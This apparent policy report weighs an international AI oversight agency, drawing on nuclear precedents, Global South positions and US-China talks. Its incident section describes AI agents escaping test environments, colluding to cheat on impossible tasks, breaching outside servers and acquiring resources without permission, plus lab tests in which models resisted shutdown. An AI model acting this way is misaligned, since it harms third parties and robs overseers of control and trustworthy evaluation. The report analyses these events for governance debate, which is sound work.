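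The experts' support for audits is similarly hard to interpret. Prominent figures in China rarely campaign openly against government policy, so officials presumably tolerate the idea of international verification. They may also find it useful to let respected scientists explore proposals that the government can later disown. Neither shows that the government agrees with the experts. In the three years since the first dialogue, Chinese officials have adopted much of the experts' language about keeping AI under human control, but not their proposal for an international audit.

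## Developing states and the objection to a nonproliferation-style regime

Most developing countries have no frontier AI developer for an agency to inspect, but many of their governments fear that an agency would protect the lead of the countries and companies already ahead. They rarely object to oversight itself, though they want it to come with technology, money and a real say in the rules. They disagree about how much control they would accept in return.

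### The argument from the nuclear treaties

The objection to a nonproliferation-style regime runs roughly as follows:

1. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) fixed a division between five countries that could keep nuclear weapons and all the others.
2. The others were supposed to get peaceful nuclear technology in return, but they received less than they expected.
3. AI rules built on capability thresholds and export controls would repeat both problems.
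4. Developing countries should therefore accept controls only if access to AI comes first, or comes with them.

Unequal rules can be worth accepting if they make everyone safer. The NPT permanently divides its members into five nuclear-weapon states and the rest, and the five still have their weapons despite promising to negotiate towards disarmament. But the treaty also gave developing countries some assurance that their neighbours weren't building a bomb, and in 1995 its members agreed to extend it indefinitely. Latin American governments had gone further on their own in 1967, when they signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region.

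The complaint about technology is also fair. The NPT doesn't say how much suppliers must share. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their controls. The IAEA pays for inspections mostly from its members' compulsory contributions, while its technical help for poorer countries depends mainly on voluntary ones. Even so, the agency has helped many developing countries with cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control.

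Governments have already made a similar promise about AI. China's 2024 General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, which the United States also supported, encourages richer countries to share knowledge and technology with poorer ones, but it isn't binding and doesn't specify how much they should share. If an agency's founding treaty used similar wording, developing countries would have good reason to distrust it.

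AI controls might not divide countries as the NPT did. The NPT chose its privileged members by the date of their first nuclear test. An agency that inspected every developer whose models passed a capability threshold would apply the same rule to everyone, and for now it would mainly inspect American and Chinese companies. A ban on new frontier projects would resemble the NPT much more, because it would keep today's leaders ahead permanently. Even equal inspections could slightly favour the leaders, since they built their businesses before they had to pay for audits.

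Export controls are the closest parallel to the nuclear regime, and they already exist. The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, warned in May 2026 that measures restricting technology flows "risk widening the AI divide". But blocking an international agency would not remove these controls, because the United States decides on its own who may buy advanced American chips. An agency might even help relax them, because exporters could more easily trust a buyer that let inspectors see how it used its chips.

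Demanding access before controls is hard to defend, because it could delay controls for decades and leave the countries making the demand exposed to the risks in the meantime. The case for getting access and controls together is much stronger, because a government that has already accepted inspections has less to bargain with.

### How unequal access is

In 2024 the UN Advisory Body found that 118 countries were in none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, and that no developing country hosted a leading computing cluster. The newer figures in the table below show a similar concentration. Those on computing power and models come from the July 2026 report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports the figures on AI use. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*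 (Global Issues, 2026) quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, on response teams.

| Measure | Figures |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | United States 75%, China 15%, all others 10% |
| Notable AI models produced, 2025 | United States 59, China 35, all others 13 |
| Working-age people using generative AI, April to June 2026 | Global North 28.8%, Global South 16.2% |
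| Incident response teams | High-income countries 500, low-income countries 6 |

The gap between the Global North and South is much smaller in using AI than in building it. People in the South are more than half as likely to use generative AI as people in the North, but developing countries other than China share only 10% of global computing power with rich countries such as Japan and France.

Fewer countries are excluded from international talks now than when the Advisory Body made its count. The Global Dialogue in Geneva drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But attending a meeting doesn't give a country much influence over AI developers, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

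Frontier AI can harm developing countries even if they don't train it. The Scientific Panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer resources to prevent and recover from attacks. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that users can bypass AI models' safety protections more easily in some languages for which developers have little data. Protections may also miss local crimes, such as a scam aimed at East Africans who use mobile money.

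These countries also do not need their own frontier models to benefit from AI. A brief published by the Scientific Panel in November 2026 says countries can build AI capacity by using existing systems, adapting open models, or building new ones, including narrower systems for particular tasks. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) quotes the Panel as saying that countries can do this while "ensuring effective guardrails are in place for frontier models". A government could therefore support strict inspections of a few frontier projects and still get tools for its farms and clinics.

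Controls on open models would hurt developing countries more. A country that runs an open model on its own computers can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut off its access. But users can also remove the model's safeguards, so an agency might want to stop developers from publishing the most dangerous models. The lower it set the threshold for a ban, the greater the number of useful models developing countries would lose.

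### The Group of 77 and African governments

The Group of 77 has linked oversight to access more clearly than any other bloc. In May 2026 it told the UN that talks on accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful if accompanied by concrete efforts" to close technological divides. The efforts it listed include training, cheaper financing, new infrastructure and technology transfer on preferential terms. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, similarly asked for a system in which everyone shares the benefits in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It argued that "a handful of large economies" could not decide the rules alone.

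These statements leave room for strong rules. The Group of 77 considers voluntary approaches insufficient for systemic risks and wants developers to build AI in a "verifiable manner", but it has not said who should do the verifying. It also insists on national sovereignty and "policy space", the freedom of countries to choose their own policies. It worries that common standards would burden countries that lack the means to apply them.

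At the Global Dialogue in July, the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said it would judge the meeting by whether more developing countries gained knowledge, technology and financing. It asked for permanent capacity-building, new sources of money, practical partnerships and better coordination within the UN, but not for an agency.

The bloc's members also differ more than its common statements suggest. It negotiates with China, which has more computing power than all the other developing countries combined. China may one day have to admit inspectors to its laboratories, while most of the bloc's members would have no comparable laboratories to inspect.

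African governments have mostly concentrated on development too. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024 that emphasises skills, infrastructure, local data and rules suited to African conditions. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali set a goal of creating a $60 billion AI fund. The Union has no known position on an IAEA-style agency.

Kenya and South Africa have gone further by signing the September 2026 call to explore an institution that could enable verification. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, Kenya had also joined Saudi Arabia in promoting an international network for AI training, to which 14 countries had nominated institutions by the time of the Delhi summit. South Africa and India are among the 14. The Kenyan government evidently sees access and control as compatible.

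### India and the Delhi summit

India has objected to unequal nuclear rules for longer than almost any other country. When governments negotiated the IAEA's statute in 1956, India's delegation argued that the planned controls would apply to countries that needed help but not to the most advanced ones. India later refused to sign the NPT, which it considers discriminatory, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

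However, India has accepted some inspections. In 2008 it accepted IAEA safeguards on more of its civilian reactors, and in return the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from a ban on nuclear trade. India kept its weapons programme outside the agreement. Critics complained that the exemption rewarded a country for staying out of the NPT. For AI, this suggests that India might admit inspectors if it got valuable technology in exchange and did not have to accept a lower status.

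The Indian government used the AI summit it hosted in Delhi in February 2026 to promote wider access to AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which called for AI to benefit everyone and supported voluntary projects to share AI resources, tools and successful applications. Leading developers separately promised to publish data on how people use AI and to improve their testing in different languages. Neither the declaration nor these promises created a body to check on developers.

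The Trump administration had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier, and in Delhi its science adviser rejected global governance of AI. The administration probably found the Delhi declaration easier to accept because it required nothing of American companies. India's approach can therefore attract both superpowers, but whether either would accept outside checks remains untested.

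India had not signed the September call when it was published, and it has no known position on an agency. It subsidises computing power for Indian developers and wants them to build their own large models, so a rule that stopped newcomers from reaching the frontier would hurt India far more than it would hurt Kenya or Barbados.

### Brazil and the BRICS statement

Brazil has also accepted nuclear inspections on its own terms. It joined the NPT only in 1998, and in 2004 it kept IAEA inspectors from seeing parts of its uranium centrifuges, citing commercial secrets. The two sides eventually agreed on a way to check the plant without full visual access. Brazil might similarly want an AI agency to protect its developers' designs.

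Brazil's government has favoured rules for AI at home and abroad. In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate passed a bill that would impose stricter duties on riskier AI systems. Brazil has also signed the agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no inspectors.

In July 2025 Brazil hosted the summit of BRICS, whose members also include Russia, India, China and South Africa. In their declaration, the leaders argued that global AI governance should "mitigate potential risks and address the needs of all countries", as TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025) reported. In a separate statement on AI, they supported every country's right to build up its own AI research and "foster technological autonomy", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*.

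Technological autonomy can conflict with control, because a country that wants to develop AI independently may not want foreigners to inspect its laboratories. The BRICS leaders did not explain how they would resolve this. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reported that their foreign ministers, in a meeting chaired by India that September, asked for AI governance under the UN with meaningful participation from developing countries. Putting governance under the UN would settle where countries negotiate the rules, but not whether anyone checks compliance.

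### Countries that want stronger controls

Some governments outside the main AI powers want binding rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI in September 2026. A convention would be a treaty that could bind the governments that joined, but Erdoğan is not known to have said whether it should include inspections.

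Pakistan, which like India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, supported calls to pace frontier AI. But it worried about who would control the technology, and warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

Kazakhstan, which signed the September call, gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and South Africa dismantled its own before joining the NPT in 1991. Both accepted the lower status that India refused. Their experience suggests that developing countries have drawn different lessons from the nuclear regime, though it doesn't prove that these two would accept strict limits on AI.

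### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Prime Minister Mia Mottley and Secretary-General Guterres used it to bring the concerns of small states into a discussion held mostly among far more powerful governments and companies. Global Issues reported before the meeting that the organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers left military AI off the agenda and did not plan a negotiated outcome.

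Mottley argued that small states rarely get to influence the rules that affect them. She agreed that a developer should be liable when its AI agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, and that her government needed a "kill switch" to stop using the developer's models during an emergency. This had to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica quoted her as saying. She also thought that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

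Making AI labs pay for damage would give them a reason to be careful even where there are no inspectors. But a Barbadian court might struggle to collect damages from an American company. The Vienna Convention of 1963, negotiated under the IAEA, addresses this problem for nuclear accidents. It makes a plant's operator liable even if nobody can prove fault, and requires courts in member countries to recognise one another's judgments. A similar treaty for AI would need to include the countries where the labs have their assets.

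A kill switch would protect Barbados from a faulty model used by its own banks or hospitals. It would do much less against an agent attacking from abroad, because the attacker would not be using the Barbadian government's account. A small country might also hesitate to switch off a system that its public services depended on. Mottley's proposal would work better if governments kept a backup, such as an open model running on computers they controlled.

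Mottley's idea that buyers should set conditions resembles one from President Macron, who told the summit by video that AI companies should have to accept the principles of November's Paris Call before entering a market. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large company would lose little if the country refused its products. The Caribbean countries could bargain together, and they would have much more influence if the European Union or India set the same conditions.

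The summit issued the *Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity*, which urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua. Participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, particularly in developing countries, and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips (GPUs). Governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together to give every country a basic level of computing power.

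A shared pool makes sense for countries that could not each keep an expensive data centre busy. Universities and companies could use it to adapt open models, and governments could test whether foreign systems worked safely in local languages. It would not make a region competitive at the frontier, and member countries would still need electricity, trained staff and permission to import the chips. The Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian had similarly warned in September that access would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain the technology, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

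Civil society organisations from the Global South want to share computing power on a larger scale. They have proposed a "CERN for AI", a public computing facility with a central hub and research centres in many places, CADE reported. They modelled it on the physics laboratory rather than the IAEA because they want a shared resource more than an inspectorate.

Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. The initiative was probably the September call. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said afterwards that the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. By then 32 countries had signed it, up from 20 at its launch.

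If so, the Bridgetown participants gave some support to exploring an institution that enables verification. This support is weaker than a commitment from their governments, because the summit held no vote and many participants did not represent a state. At the meeting, Guterres asked governments for an AI risk framework within a year. Gill had already said that countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

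### What bargain could win their support?

Access and verification can be part of the same agreement. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in 2025 that international governance had to make AI safe, prevent anyone from abusing it to gain an unfair advantage, and share its benefits globally. He also wanted agreements that countries could verify, since they might not trust each other, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Developing countries would have good reasons to support an agency on terms such as these:

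- The same inspections apply to every developer above the threshold, with no list of countries allowed to hold the technology. Governments review the threshold regularly so that it doesn't catch ordinary open models.
- Money for computing, training and local testing comes from the same compulsory budget as inspections.
- Every region elects members of the governing board, and the agency trains inspectors from developing countries.
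- Countries that let inspectors into their large data centres find it easier to import advanced chips.
- The agency warns all its members about dangerous incidents, and victims abroad can claim compensation.

Funding would probably be the hardest part. The Group of 77 asked in July for "innovative voluntary financing", which governments may find easier to accept than compulsory payments. But donors could withdraw the money after developing countries had accepted the controls, a weakness the IAEA already has. Companies whose models exceed the threshold could instead pay a fee, as firms do to some of the national regulators that supervise them.

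Countries would value different parts of the bargain. India and Brazil would probably care most about chips and their freedom to catch up. Barbados would gain more from warnings and compensation, and a country with few trained specialists might want help with testing first. An agreement that offered only training courses would be cheap but would do little for the governments with the strongest objections.

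Regional bodies could make inspections more acceptable. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The IAEA works with the agency but draws its own conclusions. Countries that shared a pool of GPUs could start in a similar way, since they would need to agree on who could use the chips and how to check what the chips were used for.

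Developing countries also have something to offer in return. If an agency covered only the countries that lead in AI today, a company could avoid inspections by training its next model somewhere else, much as shipowners register their vessels in countries with looser rules. Governments with cheap energy and room for data centres could close this loophole by joining. They could reasonably ask for technology in exchange, because they would be giving up the investment that looser rules might attract.

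## Whether AI now meets the Advisory Body's conditions for an agency

In 2024 the Advisory Body wrote that states might need a stronger institution if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. It named three possible thresholds for starting work on one. By December 2026 there was strong evidence for the first, the prospect of uncontrollable AI. There was much less evidence for the second, AI systems that nobody can trace. Experts disagree about what would count as the third, signs of superintelligence.

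The main dispute is about how serious AI's risks are, because it is easier to establish that they are concentrated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in July that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. This favours an agency, because inspectors could cover most frontier development by visiting a few companies. Misuse is more dispersed, since criminals can run open models almost anywhere.

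### The incidents of 2026

The most important new evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. *'Warning shots' for AI* is a timeline by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has long campaigned on AI risk. It describes the attack using OpenAI's own report and an independent investigation. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test in which about a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but around 1,200 found a way to communicate and began working together to cheat. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face in search of information that would help, and took full control of one server.

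Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach stopped on 12 July, for unknown reasons, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not notice the breach until 19 July, after other agents had gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May but let the evaluation continue.

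The table lists other incidents from the same timeline. The last row comes from *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

| Who disclosed it | What happened | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Models left a test environment and intruded on real companies | 3 cases in 141,006 evaluation runs |
| UK AI Security Institute, 4 August | Agents acted against real targets without permission | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
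| Independent researchers, 4 September | OpenAI agents edited a German programming wiki in May and June | About 17,000 edits |
| OpenAI, 11 September | Agents attacked the software service RubyGems two months before Hugging Face | Only "benign tasks", according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, late September | Models bypassed security controls or posted unwanted material on outside websites | Dozens of third parties notified |

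These incidents don't establish a trend. Developers began searching their records in earnest after July, so the run of disclosures may partly reflect better searching. The rates range from about one run in 47,000 at Anthropic to one in 12 at the British institute, but the two organisations ran different tests, so the figures can't show whose agents behave worse.

In its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Scientific Panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for international incident reporting but a weaker one for inspectors, who would be needed mainly if companies failed to report what they found.

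### The prospect of uncontrollable systems

The Advisory Body's first threshold requires only the "prospect" of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, judged in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control for good, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The report came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

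According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), people have lost control of an AI that acts on its own when they have no dependable way to direct it, constrain it or stop it. In July, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents, though it could probably have stopped them if it had noticed in time. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from an American think tank, points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes Samuel Hammond's similar distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true "rogue AI" that has left its servers and is evading human control. By Hammond's standard, the July agents only misbehaved.

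How much this matters depends on why the agents attacked. OpenAI can fix the problem with better barriers and monitoring if the main cause was poor cybersecurity, but if it was how developers train agents, stronger agents may find ways around the better barriers too. The Scientific Panel thinks both played a part. It considers the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

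Other evidence supports the more worrying explanation. The Panel's July report describes laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests show what is possible under artificial conditions. The Panel also found that leading models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring.

AI has therefore probably met the first threshold, because uncontrollable systems are now a realistic prospect. This does not mean a catastrophe is likely. The Panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

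### Systems that nobody can trace

Hugging Face did not know for several days whose AI agents had attacked it. It reported the attack to the police before it learned that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its role on 21 July.

The Advisory Body's threshold is stricter than this because it concerns deployed systems that nobody can trace. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test, and the company eventually identified them. The July attack came close to the threshold, but no publicly known incident in 2026 clearly meets it.

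However, the victim learned the truth because the developer searched its own records and admitted what it found, and a less honest company might have kept quiet. With open models, investigators could identify the model that carried out an attack without learning who was running it. The Panel has found that criminals already use AI to assist in cyberattacks, and Britain's AI minister told Parliament that frontier models are quickly getting better at cyber tasks. Neither point shows that AI attacks have become untraceable, since human hackers often hide their identities too.

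In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from how OpenAI designed the test environment and what its managers decided. If they are right, the July attack is traceable in the way that matters most, because regulators can investigate the decisions people made.

### Signs of superintelligence

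The Advisory Body did not define superintelligence or say which qualities would suggest it was emerging. By September 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and was speeding up OpenAI's research. These achievements are stronger evidence of emerging superintelligence than a forecast would be. But an AI can surpass every human at one kind of work and remain much weaker at another. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check whether an answer is right.

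The Panel cites research which found that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete without help has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, if leading systems can do eight-hour tasks today, they could do tasks of 26 to 64 hours a year from now. The trend covers only certain software tasks, and it could slow down.

Forecasts are even less reliable. 80,000 Hours thinks that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. An agency that took as long to negotiate as the IAEA would come too late if the shortest estimate were right, but governments would have time to negotiate one if the longest were right and they didn't wait for certainty.

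AI shows some signs of superintelligence, at least in mathematics and software. Whether these signs are enough to meet the Advisory Body's conditions for an agency depends on the definition of superintelligence, which governments have not agreed on.

### A danger the thresholds leave out

None of the three thresholds directly covers a person who deliberately misuses an AI system that works as intended. For example, someone could use a fully controllable model to help make a biological weapon, and the police could trace the model to its developer and its user. An attack with that weapon could kill many people without showing that AI was uncontrollable, untraceable or superintelligent.

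The Panel considers it a serious possibility that AI could let novices misuse biotechnology, carry out cyberattacks and manipulate financial markets. Such misuse falls under the Advisory Body's general condition, that the risks become "more serious", but not under its specific thresholds. Governments that rely only on those thresholds could miss one of the main reasons for wanting an agency.

### Who thinks the conditions have been met

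Yoshua Bengio briefed the Security Council on 23 September. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers of AI "real and imminent" and said that no member of the Council could contain them alone. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to deploy, so the rules would cover internal models like the one that did most of the damage in July. He also called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He did not ask for an IAEA-style agency. National regulators could issue the licences, though countries would still need a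 way to check that others applied the same standards.

"Imminent" was his own judgement in the speech. The findings of the Panel he co-chairs did not say when severe harm might occur. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reported that, at another UN event that week, he said that if capabilities kept growing and nobody solved alignment, it was "almost certain" that some AIs would become smart enough to get through human defences.

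Altman also told the Council that humanity "could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). AI executives may benefit from making their products sound powerful. Bengio acknowledged this suspicion but said many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour.

A much larger group had called for binding limits a year earlier. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 people and 70 organisations as supporters, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and argued that separate national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders. One supporter, Ahmet Üzümcü, has experience with international inspections as a former head of the Organisation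 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

The signatories wanted the red lines to be "clear and verifiable", with "robust enforcement mechanisms". This implies that somebody would check compliance, but they did not say who. They also left the red lines themselves to be defined later. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted that senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed but their chief executives did not, and predicted that American opposition would prevent much concrete progress. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached an agreement on red lines.

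The signatories made their appeal before the incidents of 2026, so it does not show that they think AI has crossed the Advisory Body's thresholds. They argued that governments should act before AI crosses them.

### The case that AI has not met them

Sceptics can point out that the known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the agents had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", and that it had found no evidence that they had altered its public models. OpenAI later isolated the model responsible and put its largest planned training run on hold. On this view, the companies had a serious security failure, dealt with it and learned from it.

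The July incident did little damage, but this offers limited reassurance about future incidents because the defenders were partly lucky. Most of the agents stopped for no known reason before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

A second argument is that national law is enough. Nguyen and colleagues list investigations into the incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. These authorities already exist, and they can demand documents and punish a company, which an international agency might never have the power to do.

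But investigators usually arrive after the harm, and American investigators have little power over a laboratory in China. Strict laws can also have gaps. Constantin reports that the EU's rules may not cover the internal model OpenAI blamed. Better laws could close that gap in Europe, but they would not help a country whose citizens were harmed by a developer in a state that refused to regulate it.

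The third argument is that nobody knows how the technology will develop. Governments could spend years building an agency around the dangers of 2026, only to find it useless against those of 2030. The Panel replies that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The dilemma is real, but it can justify almost any precaution if nobody considers the drawbacks. It makes a stronger case for cheap preparation, such as designing an inspectorate and training its staff, than for giving an agency sweeping powers immediately.

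### Thresholds without a measure or a judge

The Advisory Body did not specify how to measure its thresholds, and nobody is responsible for declaring that AI has crossed one. Two governments could therefore agree on what happened in July but disagree about whether AI had crossed a threshold.

Better measures are possible. The Panel reports that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology applied its own list of warning signs to the July attack and found at least two: the agent acquired resources without permission, and it pursued a goal its developers had not intended. Neither the companies' thresholds nor the institute's list has any official status. The science is also unsettled, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*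 still lists how to assess loss-of-control risk as a subject for research.

Governments could ask the Scientific Panel to choose some measures and report when AI reaches them. The Panel could probably do this without breaking its rule against recommending policies, because governments would still decide how to respond.

### What would change minds

A sceptic should worry more if an AI system copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its developer tried to shut it down. An attack that investigators could not attribute to anyone would be strong evidence that AI had met the second threshold. The argument from national law would be weakened most if a developer caused serious harm abroad and its own government refused to act.

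Supporters of an agency should worry less if stronger models repeatedly stayed within their limits, even in tests they could not recognise as tests. A reliable way to verify a model's goals should reassure them even more. So should evidence that national regulators could examine internal models and stop a dangerous one before it did any harm.

Much of this evidence would have to come from inside AI companies. Three researchers from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out the only independent investigation of the July attack, with six days of supervised access to OpenAI. Their review did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and no outsider has published an account of that intrusion.

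## Whether an agency could work without the United States or China

An agency could start work without the United States or China, but it could check very little frontier development, because most of it takes place in those two countries. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither is known to have offered to allow inspections of his country's developers.

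### Where the computing power and the chips are

An agency without the United States or China could inspect only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, according to the UN Scientific Panel's figures for 2025. The share would rise to a quarter if China joined without the United States, and to 85% if the United States joined without China. These figures exclude any clusters that governments or companies have kept secret.

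Companies in several countries help make the leading AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Two of the three main suppliers of the fast memory the chips need are South Korean.

China wants to depend less on this supply chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he thinks China has ordered few of them because it is developing its own chips, which he believes are "probably many years behind". If Chinese chips catch up, foreign suppliers will have less influence over Chinese laboratories, and inspectors will learn less from those suppliers' sales records about how much computing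 power China has.

### Wait for both, start without them, or let them go first

Some people think an agency is pointless until both countries join. A limit on frontier AI does little if it applies only to countries with no frontier developers. If just one of the two joined, it would hold back its own companies but not its rival's, so neither has much reason to join first. Liu Gang, the Chinese economist, took a milder position in September, saying that meaningful governance required all the major technology players, Zhang reported.

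The nuclear regime did useful work without some major powers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but China and France did not join until 1992. Inspectors could do most of their work without Chinese or French cooperation because their main job was to check countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency, by contrast, would mainly need to inspect the countries leading in AI, including the United States and China, so it would depend more on their cooperation.

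Others think that willing countries should build the agency first and use their markets and supply chains to bring in the United States and China later. This would provide a practical strategy for the September call, which asked for an institution capable of verification. The willing countries are also already exposed to the risks. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the prime minister of Australia, which signed the call, disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

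The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. Its members restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members, giving other countries a reason to join. A coalition could similarly refuse to buy AI services from developers that reject inspections, or to supply them with equipment.

But the United States helped to lead the ozone negotiations, whereas this time it would be a target. It could respond with tariffs. It also has some control over the export of ASML's machines, because they contain American parts, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on its military support. The United States and its allies already withhold their best chips and chipmaking machines from China, so the coalition would have fewer exports left to threaten to cut off. An offer to relax those controls would appeal more to China, but it would need American consent.

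A third approach is to start with a deal between the United States and China and create an agency later. IFP's proposal to use the two countries' dialogue to prepare verification measures would be a step toward this, as would Amodei's idea that states should verify each other's commitments. Two governments can usually negotiate faster than 193, and each would gain useful information about the other's laboratories.

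The history of the NPT gives this approach some support. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament conference, where other countries asked for changes. The drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two sides had not agreed on it. But the IAEA had already existed for ten years, so they did not have to create an inspectorate from nothing.

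Other countries might not like what the United States and China agree on. The two powers could write rules that protect their own lead, the kind of gatekeeping Pakistan warned about. They could also stop at a bilateral deal, especially since the Trump administration opposes any global body.

The three approaches conflict less than they seem to. Willing countries can develop standards and inspection methods now, but a limit on frontier training would need the participation of both the United States and China. The main question is whether those two countries are moving towards a verifiable agreement.

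### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and supported the UN as the main channel for governance. The two sides issued no joint statement and are not known to have held a second round before President Biden left office.

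Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. They did not create a way to verify that either country was doing this, which would be extremely difficult because each would have to let a rival examine its nuclear command systems.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* suggests that the leaders touched on AI only lightly, and notes that neither government's account explicitly mentioned their growing technology competition. In July, Chinese state media and commentators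 said the Americans wanted AI talks because they feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced two agreements on AI. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the governments agreed to hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

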